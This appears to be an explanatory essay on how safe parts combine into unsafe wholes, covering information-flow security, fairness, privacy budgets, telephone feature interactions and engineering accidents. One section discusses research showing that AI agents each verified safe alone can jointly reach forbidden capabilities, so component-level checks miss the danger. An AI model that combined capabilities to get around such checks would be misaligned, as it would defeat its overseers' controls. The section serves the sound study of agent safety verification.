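Secrecy is harder to write contracts about than load, which a meter can measure at any moment. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that computers that keep secrets on their own may stop doing so when connected. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) is one of his papers on the subject.

In this setting, a system handles both secret and public messages. Its designers worry that a user with access to secrets may unknowingly run a malicious program, which then signals to an outsider through the public messages. Under one strict definition of security, whatever an outsider sees must be consistent with every sequence of secret inputs, including no secret inputs at all.

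*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996) gives a counterexample that needs only arithmetic. System A receives secret messages and can send out any number of secret messages at any time. At some point it outputs the public word "stop", then "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages have gone in or out so far. An outsider who reads "odd" learns nothing about the inputs, because there could have been two inputs and one output, no inputs and one output, or any other odd total.

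System B works in the same way, except that it receives "stop" where A sends it. It is just as secure as A.

When A and B are connected, each system's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's "stop" goes to B. If three secret messages pass between them and nothing arrives from outside, each system counts three and outputs "odd". If one secret message also reaches A from outside, A counts four and outputs "even", while B still outputs "odd". Anyone who sees the two words differ can conclude that a secret message came in from outside.

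Neither system malfunctioned. A's messages had hidden its inputs because an outsider could never tell how many of each there had been. Once B counts the same messages, an outsider can cancel them out by comparing the two public words. The leak here is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

McLean explained why the method of contracts doesn't prevent this. When A outputs "even" and B outputs "odd", the system leaks because no possible run has the same public words and no message from outside. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs rather than checking each one alone, so this kind of security is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, and Abadi and Lamport's principle doesn't apply to it.

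McLean's argument has the odd consequence that removing some of a system's possible behaviors can make it reveal secrets. If a charger never exceeds its limit, a version of it that does fewer things won't exceed the limit either. But suppose a system's public output could be anything, whatever the secret input, so that the output reveals nothing about the input. If the system is restricted to the runs in which its public output copies its secret input, it reveals the entire input, although it does nothing that the original couldn't have done.

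McLean also identified feedback as the kind of connection that causes the trouble. He used another of McCullough's examples, in which two connected systems may each issue a public notice that there is nothing to cancel. The relevant property survives when one system merely feeds another, so the failure had to come from feedback. Security of this kind requires that, for any two possible runs, there is a third that combines the public part of one with the secret part of the other. Feedback rules out many runs, because each system's output must fit what the other sends back, and the third run may be one of them.

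McLean calculated how much information the two systems can leak once connected. If both process secret messages fast enough, each system alone issues its notice half the time, whatever a malicious program does, and so leaks nothing. After they are connected, both notices appear together a quarter of the time when the program blocks secret input, and never when it floods the systems with secret input. The program can use this difference to leak about 0.17 bits per symbol.

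*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) restores the guarantee with a stricter property called *restrictiveness*. If every component has this property, so does the whole system, even with feedback. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that the system's later public behaviour depends on. For example, a secret message followed immediately by "stop" must have the same public result as "stop" alone. System B fails this test because one more message turns "odd" into "even".

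Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that a related property, non-interference, composes when there is no feedback, and they gave a way of connecting components that preserves it when there is. McLean's own proposed property, separability, is also preserved under feedback and is simpler than restrictiveness, but it suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones. A designer who wants secure parts to make a secure whole can therefore either demand more of each part or take care in how they are connected.

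### Fair advertisers competing for one slot

Fairness raises a similar problem without any messages passing between the parts. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances. In symbols,

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v),

where p(u) is the probability that person u gets the good outcome and D(u, v) measures how different u and v are for that task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, D is zero and they must have exactly the same chance of seeing the advert for it.

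Suppose that a web page has room for one advert, and that a job advertiser and a grocery company both want it. Ann and Bea are equally qualified, so the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Ann is likelier to buy groceries, so the grocery company bids for her with probability 0.6 and for Bea with probability 0.2, and the fairness measure for groceries allows that difference. If both bid, the grocery company wins. The job advert appears only when the grocery company stays out:

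Ann: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32
Bea: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64

Bea is twice as likely to see the job, although both advertisers were fair and neither took any account of the other.

The figures for Ann and Bea are invented, but the theorem behind them is general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks for which people are not all alike, there are classifiers that are each fair in isolation but become unfair when they compete for one slot, whatever rule decides the winner. Letting the job advertiser win would only move the unfairness to groceries or to a different pair of people. Dwork and Ilvento also believe that the problem is common in practice, based on observational work such as Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's study, in which adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the same people.

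In their repair, the page first picks an advertiser at random, without looking at the person, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show an advert. With even odds, Ann and Bea each see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The advertisers need not coordinate or change anything. But the slot stays empty more often (30% of the time for Ann, up from 8%), which a company that sells advertising may not accept.

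Composition can reduce unfairness as well as increase it. Suppose applicants each try two similar colleges that decide independently, and what matters is getting into at least one. If each college admits one applicant with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, a gap the fairness measure permits, their overall chances are 0.36 and 0.19, and the gap grows to 0.17. For two stronger applicants, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 at each college, the overall chances are 0.99 and 0.96, and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

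Components that look unfair on their own can form a fair system. If one company shows a job advert only to people born on odd dates, and a second shows the same advert only to everyone else, then everyone sees the advert, but an auditor who examined either company alone would object. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system is not enough to establish whether the system is fair.

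### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

The most recent results deal with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents what agents can do as a set of capabilities and rules for which capabilities make others available. A rule may require several capabilities at once. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph, whereas in an ordinary graph each link runs from one point to one other point.

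The *closure* of a group of agents is the set of capabilities the group can reach. It contains the capabilities the agents already hold and everything added by repeatedly applying each rule whose prerequisites are all in the set, until nothing new appears. A group is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Spera's counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and a single rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f.

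- An agent that holds only u₁ can reach {u₁}, so it is safe.
- An agent that holds only u₂ can reach {u₂}, so it is safe.
- The two agents together hold {u₁, u₂}, the rule applies, and they reach {u₁, u₂, f}.

The high-voltage cabinet fits this pattern, with the unlocked door as u₁ and the restored current as u₂. The joint prerequisite is essential because if every rule needed only one capability, one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could, and checking each agent alone would find it.

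Anyone can verify this by hand, and Spera writes that the effect is "not a new mathematical observation". It was already familiar in logic and in computer security, where attackers have long combined harmless-looking permissions. He presents his contribution as a precise version of it for AI agents. He works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has filed a provisional patent on the methods, so he has a commercial interest in the problem being important. The paper also mistakenly implies, in one of its theorems, that two capabilities acquired together never add more than the sum of what each adds alone. In the three-capability example, each adds one capability alone, but together they add three. The counterexample doesn't depend on that theorem.

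Spera's conclusion that "any architecture relying solely on component-level safety guarantees is structurally incomplete" is too broad. His theorem covers only checks of whether an agent can reach f by itself. A stricter check could forbid every agent to hold u₁. No combination of approved agents would then reach f by this rule, and the guarantee would rest entirely on individual components. But like the 3.75 kW limit, this check would also forbid harmless things, since nobody could open the cabinet even with the power off.

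Spera examined 900 records of AI systems carrying out tasks with several tools, drawn from two public collections, and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). Joint dependencies can be harmless. In his example, an agent can book a flight only after it has both a price and visa clearance. Spera acknowledges that the 42.6% therefore doesn't measure how often harm occurs. In one collection, an automated rule identified the dependencies and people checked a tenth of the cases. He had not yet finished repeating the study on two further collections.

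Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that whether each agent is safe alone does not determine whether a group of them is safe. In their construction, some agents only send a number. Others each run a dangerous program if they receive their own number and stop otherwise. Every agent is harmless alone, and a sender and a receiver are unsafe together only if their numbers match.

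Therefore, no list of approved agents can sort all the pairs correctly. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so the list must include all four agents. But it then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which are dangerous together.

A contract that required an agent never to run the dangerous program, whatever messages it received, would reject every receiver. A list of approved pairs based on this contract would never include a dangerous pair, but it would also exclude sender 1 with receiver 2, which is harmless.

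### A loss that people can calculate

Between properties that survive composition intact and properties that may vanish, there is at least one that weakens at a known rate. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, protects people whose records are in a database by adding random noise to the answers it gives. Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ only in one person's record. The guarantee is that for any set S of possible answers,

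Pr[answer to D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer to D′ is in S].

The number ε limits how much anyone can learn about that person from the answer. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105.

Now suppose the database answers two questions, with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ and fresh noise each time. The probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of two probabilities, so the factors multiply:

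e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The privacy losses add, even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a total loss of at most 1, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.72. A hundred such answers have a total loss of at most 10. A sharper theorem lowers that bound to about 6.3 if we accept a one-in-a-million chance that it fails.

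The guarantee weakens as more questions are answered, and after enough of them it protects very little. But the database owner can set a limit on the total loss in advance, count every question toward it, and stop answering when the limit is reached. This doesn't require anyone to predict what an attacker will do with the answers.

As with the load on the transformer, the danger is a sum, and the weakness is that somebody has to keep the running total. If two hospitals hold the same patient's records and each uses a budget of 1, the patient's total loss may be as high as 2. The theorem gives that figure correctly, but neither hospital has a reason to calculate it.

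### From possible to likely

McCullough, Dwork and Ilvento, Spera, and Franco and Gershenson all prove that some good parts combine into a bad whole. One such example is enough to rule out a guarantee that safe services always make a safe system. The proofs don't measure how many real combinations are unsafe, so they don't show that most are.

In Franco and Gershenson's construction, 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers give a million possible pairs, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A pair picked at random has only a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous, but a thousand pairs picked at random have about a 63% chance of including at least one that is. Developers connect related components rather than picking at random, which could make dangerous pairs more or less common than these figures suggest.

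## Feature interactions in telephone networks and later modular products

Telephone companies ran into the consequence gap early because they built their software one addition at a time. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let them add functions to a line without changing the wiring. Each addition, such as call waiting or voicemail, is a *feature*, which *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. Different developers usually wrote the features and tested each one by itself, but the features all altered the same thing, a live call between people.

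A *feature interaction* occurs when one feature changes or defeats the behaviour of another while both are active. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, dates awareness of the problem to the late 1980s. By the time he wrote, exchanges had hundreds of features and were among the largest software systems in the world.

### Two features and one incoming call

Suppose Bob subscribes to call waiting, which beeps when a second caller tries to reach him, and to a kind of call forwarding that sends callers to his office when his line is busy. While he is talking to Alice, Carol calls. The exchange finds the line busy, which triggers both features.

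Forwarding would send Carol's call to the office without a beep on Bob's line, while call waiting would give Bob the beep and leave the office phone silent. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) open *Feature interaction* with this pair and point out that the subscriber loses something he expected either way. According to a seminar report from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, the exchange may even enter an undefined state, because nobody specified what should happen. Each feature's specification is complete for a line that has only that feature.

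### Calling home to reach a blocked number

Bredereke's main example involves call forwarding and outgoing-call screening, which blocks calls from a line to listed numbers. Parents might use screening to stop a teenager from ringing an expensive number. The teenager can get round it in four steps:

1. He sets the home line to forward its calls to the blocked number.
2. He picks up the home phone and dials his own number.
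3. Screening compares the dialled number with the list, doesn't find it there and lets the call go ahead.
4. Forwarding redirects the call to the blocked number.

Applying forwarding first and then screening the result stops the teenager but creates a different fault. Suppose a man has blocked long-distance calls from his line, then goes to stay with a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards his calls there. Whenever anyone rings him, forwarding turns the call into a long-distance one, and screening blocks it.

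In both cases, a call reaches the line and forwarding directs it to a blocked number. Changing the order of the features can only make the exchange connect both calls or block both, but the parents want their call blocked and the traveller wants his connected.

Bredereke traces the trouble to the term "called user". Without forwarding, the phone that rang was always the one whose number had been dialled, and screening relied on this. In the language of assume-guarantee contracts, this was an unwritten assumption. His remedy is to redefine every feature that depends on the called user to account for forwarding. Screening could then mean that nobody calling from this line may end up connected to a listed number. The exchange blocks the teenager's call because it starts on the line, but lets the aunt's call through because it starts elsewhere. The teenager could still get around the block by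 ringing home from a neighbour's phone.

The two features may also belong to different people. Calder and colleagues describe a user who has blocked calls to Carol's number and rings Bob, whose phone forwards to Carol. The features may then be active at different stages of the call and in different parts of the network, which makes the interaction much harder to find.

### Counting the combinations

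A company with 100 features has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of features and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples. If each took an hour to consider, one engineer would need about two and a half working years for the pairs and about 80 for the triples. The next feature would add 100 pairs and 4,950 triples. The number of groups of all sizes is about 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number.

Each pair also needs several tests, because the result depends on who subscribes to which feature and who calls whom. Kolberg and Magill (2002) studied 12 common features in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*. These made 66 pairs but 1,026 arrangements of callers and subscribers, or about 16 per pair.

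Checking features in pairs isn't always enough. If Alice forwards her calls to Bob, Bob forwards his to Carol and Carol forwards hers to Alice, a call to any of them loops. If any one of them turns forwarding off, every call gets through. An engineer who had seen two people forward calls to each other would probably anticipate this fault, but there is no reason to expect every three-way fault to resemble a two-way one so closely.

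The arithmetic gives the number of combinations to examine, not the number that go wrong. Most pairs of features may never affect each other. Kolberg and Magill therefore built a quick filter to pick out the arrangements worth a closer look. They described each feature by the connection a caller attempts and the connection that results. Forwarding, for example, is

(A, B) → (A, C),

because A tries to reach B and gets C. Screening replaces B with a recorded announcement. Six rules then compare the descriptions. One of them flags any two features that respond to the same attempted connection on the same person's line, as call waiting and forwarding do.

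The filter flagged 95 of the 1,026 arrangements, a little over 9%. If a set of 100 features behaved the same way, it would have about 77,000 arrangements, and engineers would still have to examine about 7,100 by hand.

### Methods of detection and control, and their costs

Engineers can look for interactions before they build anything. In one formal method, they write models F₁ and F₂ of two features, and properties φ₁ and φ₂ that the respective models must satisfy. They first confirm that each model satisfies its own property, then combine the models and check whether the combination satisfies both. If it doesn't, the two features interact.

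Calder and colleagues found that writing the models was useful in itself because it forced engineers to state assumptions they had left vague. But a combined model can have too many states for a computer to search, and an inaccurate model can give wrong results about the real system. Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005) explain in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS* that no program can find every interaction among arbitrary features. Their tool checks for six symptoms, such as two features that share a trigger but produce different results.

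Putting the features in a fixed order of priority takes much less work. *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) describes exchanges that stack features on top of the basic call. The top feature gets the first chance to act on an incoming message, and may pass it down, absorb it or replace it with another. The exchange can then always resolve a conflict, but it does so the same way for every subscriber, and no order is correct in the screening example.

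Priority can also stop a feature from acting, but it can't make the feature do anything new. In Lydie du Bousquet's tests of caller display, which shows the caller's number, a call was forwarded from one subscriber's phone to another's. The number appeared on the first phone, which wasn't ringing, but not on the second, which was. Giving priority to forwarding removed the number from the first phone, but the second still didn't show it.

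A *feature manager* is a program that monitors calls and resolves conflicts between features as they happen. Some managers use tables of which features clash, and somebody has to extend those tables for every new feature. One experimental manager worked without tables. When more than one feature tried to handle the same event, it treated this as an interaction, tried out the possible outcomes and chose among them by priority. Managers slow the network down and work with very little information, so many designs end the call when features conflict. Calder and colleagues thought this might not be such a bad solution, since losing a call does little harm and a cleverer outcome might confuse the users anyway.

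Other designs resolve conflicts between features by negotiation. A small program represents each feature and exchanges proposals with the others until they find an outcome that all can accept, sometimes with a mediator's help. One version gives each possible outcome a desirability score from 0 to 100, adjusts the scores during the call and picks the outcome with the highest score. Mitel, a telephone equipment maker, used negotiation in a commercial product. However, features in the existing network had almost no way to communicate, so companies often had to alter the network first. Negotiation also required someone to define in advance which goals conflict.

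Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave proposed redesigning the software to address the problem. In their Distributed Feature Composition, each feature is one or more separate boxes along the path of a call. A box receives signals and passes them on, changed or unchanged, so developers can add one without rewriting the others. Zave's employer, AT&T Research, recommended the design, and Calder and colleagues list it among the few with published work at industrial scale. Somebody still has to decide the order of the boxes, and a company with an existing network has to rebuild a great deal. Bredereke, who favoured layered designs of this general kind, warned that changing such large software infrastructure is extremely expensive.

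Competition between companies weakens the methods used before deployment. Rival firms that sell features on the same network keep their designs private, and nobody has a full list of the features running on it. Calder and colleagues concluded that interactions between different firms' features could be handled only at run time, by methods that need no detailed knowledge of the features. These methods were also the hardest to develop. In their review, they counted one paper on run-time methods for every two on software engineering and four on formal methods.

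### The detection contests

In 1998 researchers held a contest to compare their tools for detecting feature interactions. According to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), entrants had to use automated methods to find interactions between pairs of features from written requirements, before anyone had built the features. The organisers' account, *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), reports that six teams entered and that the contest had two phases. Entrants had five months to analyse ten features. The organisers then released two more, which added 21 pairs to the original 45, and allowed about two weeks to analyse them.

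*Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes the winning team's approach. The team wrote a program for each feature and simulated a network with four users. A generator produced random but physically possible actions, such as lifting the receiver, dialling and hanging up, while a checker compared the network's behaviour with what each feature was supposed to do. The team ran about a million test cases on each of 78 configurations.

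The best tool in the contest reported 83 interactions. The contest committee had its own list of the interactions it believed existed. It rejected 14 of the 83 and found that the team had missed 19. Du Bousquet also writes that three quarters of the 83 were valid, which would mean about 21 rejections. With either number of rejections, the tool found a little over three quarters of the committee's list.

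Some of the missed interactions involved call waiting. With most features, putting the receiver down ends the call, but with call waiting the exchange may ring back to connect a caller on hold. The feature descriptions had left implicit how a call ends, so the team never wrote a property about it, and no number of test cases could have revealed a violation.

Du Bousquet also tried a model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach, on 12 of the simpler pairs. Unlike testing, a model checker can prove that an interaction is absent, but this one ran out of memory or time on four of the pairs. Testing had found 12 interactions among the 12 pairs, and the model checker confirmed six. The other six were in the four pairs that it couldn't finish.

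The organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest, in 2000, encouraged entrants to look at groups of three features and hoped to produce a catalogue of interactions. The Contest Committee said it would judge tools by how many features they could describe and how many valid interactions they found, criteria that did not count false alarms. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) report in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* that the contest drew several submissions.

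### Interactions that people want

One interaction the committee rejected in 1998 involved Teen Line, a feature that restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless someone enters a code. Du Bousquet's team inferred that the subscriber shouldn't pay for any call during those hours unless someone had entered the code. But forwarding an incoming call incurs a charge, so the tool reported an interaction. The committee ruled that the team's inference wasn't a requirement of the feature. A parent who bought Teen Line to control the bill might have agreed with the team.

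Zave complains that most research treats every feature interaction as a fault, when some are the reason for having features. In her example, several features handle a busy line, each with its own priority. If forwarding to a colleague has higher priority than voicemail, voicemail doesn't run, even though it is described as running whenever the line is busy. This is a feature interaction by any definition, and it is what the subscriber wanted. It also lets developers add another busy-line feature without editing the existing ones.

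The same behaviour can be right for one subscriber and wrong for another. In two of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. In the first, Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, working at Carol's desk, so a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone. In the second, Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office and Carol is Bob's secretary, so a call for Alice should ring in Bob's office without being forwarded to Carol. The forwarding settings are identical in both examples, so no analysis of the features can determine which result is correct.

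A program can establish that one feature changes another's behaviour, but it can't identify a fault until someone supplies a statement of what the users want. All 95 arrangements that Kolberg and Magill's filter flagged involved something that might annoy somebody, but Kolberg and Magill admitted that many would suit some subscribers. Gorse and colleagues attribute the lack of an accepted formal definition of the problem to this dependence on what users want.

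That makes telephone features harder to judge than the 400 chargers on one transformer, since nobody wants the transformer to overload. Telephone features may be more like most of the work AI services will do for people, where the requirements are also partly unstated and vary between clients.

### Cars, homes and other software

Other products built from optional parts have the same problem. The Dagstuhl report gives advanced cruise control as an example of a planned interaction in cars, because its designers meant it to extend the basic version. Emergency braking is a stronger example, since it must override cruise control to be useful. A telephone exchange can drop a call when two features conflict, but a car at 70 miles an hour has no equally harmless fallback.

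In a home, the person who combines the features may be the owner, who has no specifications. In an invented example, one rule saves electricity by switching off every socket when the house is empty, and another sends the owner a message if the freezer gets warm. The freezer and the device that sends the message are both plugged into sockets, so on the first day of a holiday the food begins to thaw and no message arrives. Each rule is sensible, and the owner could test either one alone without finding a fault.

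It is much less clear how often such interactions occur in real products. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote in a position paper that, after years of progress on methods, researchers still did not know enough about which kinds of interaction occur in real systems. Some later work has focused on helping programmers find interactions when no specifications exist. *VarXplorer*, the tool tested in *Exploring feature interactions without specifications* (2018), tracks how features affect a running program and draws a graph of which ones suppress or require others. In an experiment with 24 participants, people using the graphs identified suspicious interactions more than three times as fast, though someone still has to decide which of those interactions are faults.

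### Known interactions as a guide to unknown ones

Calder and colleagues criticized a decade of research on telephone features because most of the experiments were small and used interactions that people already knew about, although the goal was to find new ones. They credited the two contests with turning up some unexpected interactions, so the tools could find new ones, but how well they could do so is difficult to measure.

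Testing on known cases is useful because without a list of correct answers nobody can tell what a tool has missed. Kolberg and Magill's filter missed none of the known interactions in its 12 features, but they conceded that three of its six rules could be seen as aimed at two of those features, an automatic ring-back service and an alarm call. A perfect score on the cases that shaped the rules is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a new feature. The 1998 contest was better designed in this respect, because the organisers held two features back until the tools were ready.

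Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many interactions both have missed. Suppose one team finds 60 interactions, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two thirds. If its 50 are also two thirds of all the interactions, there are 75 in total. The teams have found 70 between them, so about five remain.

The estimate works only if the two teams miss interactions independently. If both read the same description of call waiting and both assume that hanging up ends the call, they will miss the same interactions, and the estimate will be too low. The hardest interactions to find are likely to be of this kind, because they depend on something everybody assumed.

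A list of causes may be more useful for new products than a list of cases, because an engineer can look for each cause in a product that has nothing to do with telephones. Zave's list of causes includes conflicts over a shared resource, users with opposing goals, exceptions to general rules, signals with more than one meaning, and methods designed for two parties that developers later use for several. She went through the list and found that internet telephony would relieve only one cause, signals with more than one meaning, although some people had suggested it would make the whole problem go away.

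## Accident investigations in which the parts worked as specified

When the parts of a chemical plant, a spacecraft or an airliner interact badly, people may die or a mission may end. Investigators then spend months working out what each part did, sometimes to the second.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson calls a loss caused by failed parts a *component failure accident*, even if one failure sets off the next. She calls a component interaction accident a "system accident" in that paper.

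Engineers have traditionally guarded against failures by making parts more reliable and by adding spares. A spare pump helps if the first pump breaks, but not if both pumps receive the same bad instruction. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 for a similar reason. According to Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, its main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected value, and both shut down as designed. Spares can also introduce new problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the extra system that managed the redundancy.

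### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson's alternative to counting failures is STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It starts from *constraints*, which are conditions that must hold for the system to be safe, such as "no power while the cabinet door is open". A *controller*, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, enforces a constraint by acting on a process. Sensors and reports give the controller *feedback* about the results. The controller chooses actions using a *process model*, which is the information it holds about the current state of the process and how its actions will change that state.

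A thermostat's process model can be a single number, the temperature at the wall. If somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat, it registers 25 degrees in a 15-degree room, and the heating stays off even though the thermostat and the boiler both work as specified.

An investigator who uses STAMP therefore asks which constraint the system violated, which controller should have enforced it, and why that controller didn't. Perhaps nobody gave it the constraint, or its process model no longer matched the process. STAMP also covers accidents in which parts fail. In the space shuttle Challenger, a rubber ring failed to keep hot gas inside a booster joint, but Leveson also looks at the feedback. Earlier flights had produced evidence of damage to the rings, and engineers had worried about how they behaved in cold weather, yet the people who approved launches did not deal adequately with either. She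 asks the same questions about managers and regulators, and she based a hazard analysis method, STPA, on STAMP.

STAMP's breadth is also a weakness. After any accident, somebody can name a constraint that nothing enforced, so a case that fits the model is no evidence for it. A fairer test is whether STAMP helps investigators find useful facts they would otherwise have missed.

### Perrow's earlier theory

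The term "system accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who blamed such accidents on two features of a system. One is *interactive complexity*, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, where each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little slack for anyone to step in. A university has plenty of unplanned interactions but is loosely coupled, so a timetable clash can wait a few days, while operators have to respond quickly to a reactor that is heating up.

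Perrow held that a system with both features will eventually have accidents, however careful its operators are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity. Leveson agrees with much of this, including the point about safety devices. But the accidents Perrow describes typically begin with several small failures that combine in an unexpected way, whereas those Leveson describes can happen without any failure. Perrow was also more pessimistic and thought society should give up some technologies, while Leveson wants engineers to find the missing constraints and enforce them. A company can use Perrow's theory to recognize that its plant is of a dangerous type, but not to identify which valve to worry about.

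The accidents at a reactor in England, on Mars, over Überlingen and in Tempe all involved tight coupling, with between a few seconds and a few minutes to act. This supports Perrow less than it appears to, because in a slower system somebody would probably have fixed the problem before it caused an accident that needed a report.

### A reactor that held still

In 1982 the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described an accident at a batch reactor in England, which Leveson retells as an example of a system accident. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser, which removed the heat. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was.

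One day the computer had added catalyst and had just begun to increase the water flow when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls unchanged, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, its relief valve opened, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leaving the controls alone is safe if the plant is in a steady state. The instruction depended on this unstated condition, which probably held for most of a batch. In STAMP's terms, the missing constraint was that cooling must match the catalyst already in the reactor.

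No component represented the harm. Nothing in Leveson's account suggests that the emergency instruction depended on temperature. The relief valve's job was to prevent an explosion, which it did by releasing the chemicals. The computer could have acted in time, since it only had to finish increasing the water flow.

Either the gearbox or its sensor was probably faulty. But a gearbox low on oil doesn't normally empty a reactor into the air, and the instruction was meant to handle such faults.

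### Forty metres above Mars

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never sent another signal. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project for NASA, appointed a board to investigate. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board traced the probable cause to the software that determined when the spacecraft was on the ground.

The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that signaled when the leg touched the surface. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown.

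The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. In tests, the jolt usually set off the sensors for between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always cover two readings. JPL's board worked out what would happen next:

1. The software stored "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The leg stopped shaking and its sensor returned to normal, but the stored value stayed.
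3. At 40 metres, the radar triggered the part of the program that could stop the engines. The software first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position, found none, and passed them all as healthy.
4. With a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, the software shut down the engines.

The lander would then have fallen for a little over two seconds and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour. Its process model had been wrong for about a minute before the error had any effect. One line of code to reset the stored value would have prevented the shutdown, and engineers added that line to the next lander's software.

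The system engineers had tried to guard against false signals by requiring the software not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height they later changed to 40 metres. But the software's own specification omitted this requirement. Another requirement, based on trouble in earlier missions, made the software start reading the sensors well before landing to keep the processor's workload steady. A test of the legs in June 1997 revealed the false signal, but nobody recognised its importance. Two weeks later, programmers and engineers reviewed the code together, but the engineer responsible for the sensors didn't attend.

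A year later, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running. This test might have exposed the problem, but the sensors gave no signal because of an error in a wiring drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing on the footpads by hand, but never repeated the full test. A test engineer working on the next lander discovered the flaw after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and being surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

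The lander had good evidence that it was still in the air, because its radar had just measured a height of 40 metres, but the shutdown logic used the measurement only as permission to act. The software had about a minute to reject false signals, which the system's requirements called for but its own specification did not. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts had listed a false touchdown signal as a possible cause of loss, but the description of the software from Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, left them with no concerns.

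JPL's board could not confirm this explanation because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board had "little doubt" about the probable cause but listed six other plausible ones, including ground too steep or rough for a landing. Engineers confirmed that the flaw existed by twice unfolding the next lander's legs in a chamber that reproduced Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one false signal lasted long enough to shut down the engines.

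### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, draws on the flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

Air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft well apart. If they fail, an onboard system called TCAS provides a second defence. The units on two approaching aircraft exchange signals and select opposite manoeuvres, then advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

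The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the advice to climb, and another remarked that the controller was guiding them down. The crew continued to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, switching off the autopilot about two seconds after the advice. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the advice.

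Either TCAS or the controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision on its own. If the controller had given no instruction, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. With the instruction but no TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it, closer than the rules allow but most likely without a collision.

Leveson uses "controller" for both people and automated systems, and each controller here had an incomplete process model. TCAS had no way to receive the instructions given by the air traffic controller in Zurich. He could learn what TCAS had advised only from the pilots, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision.

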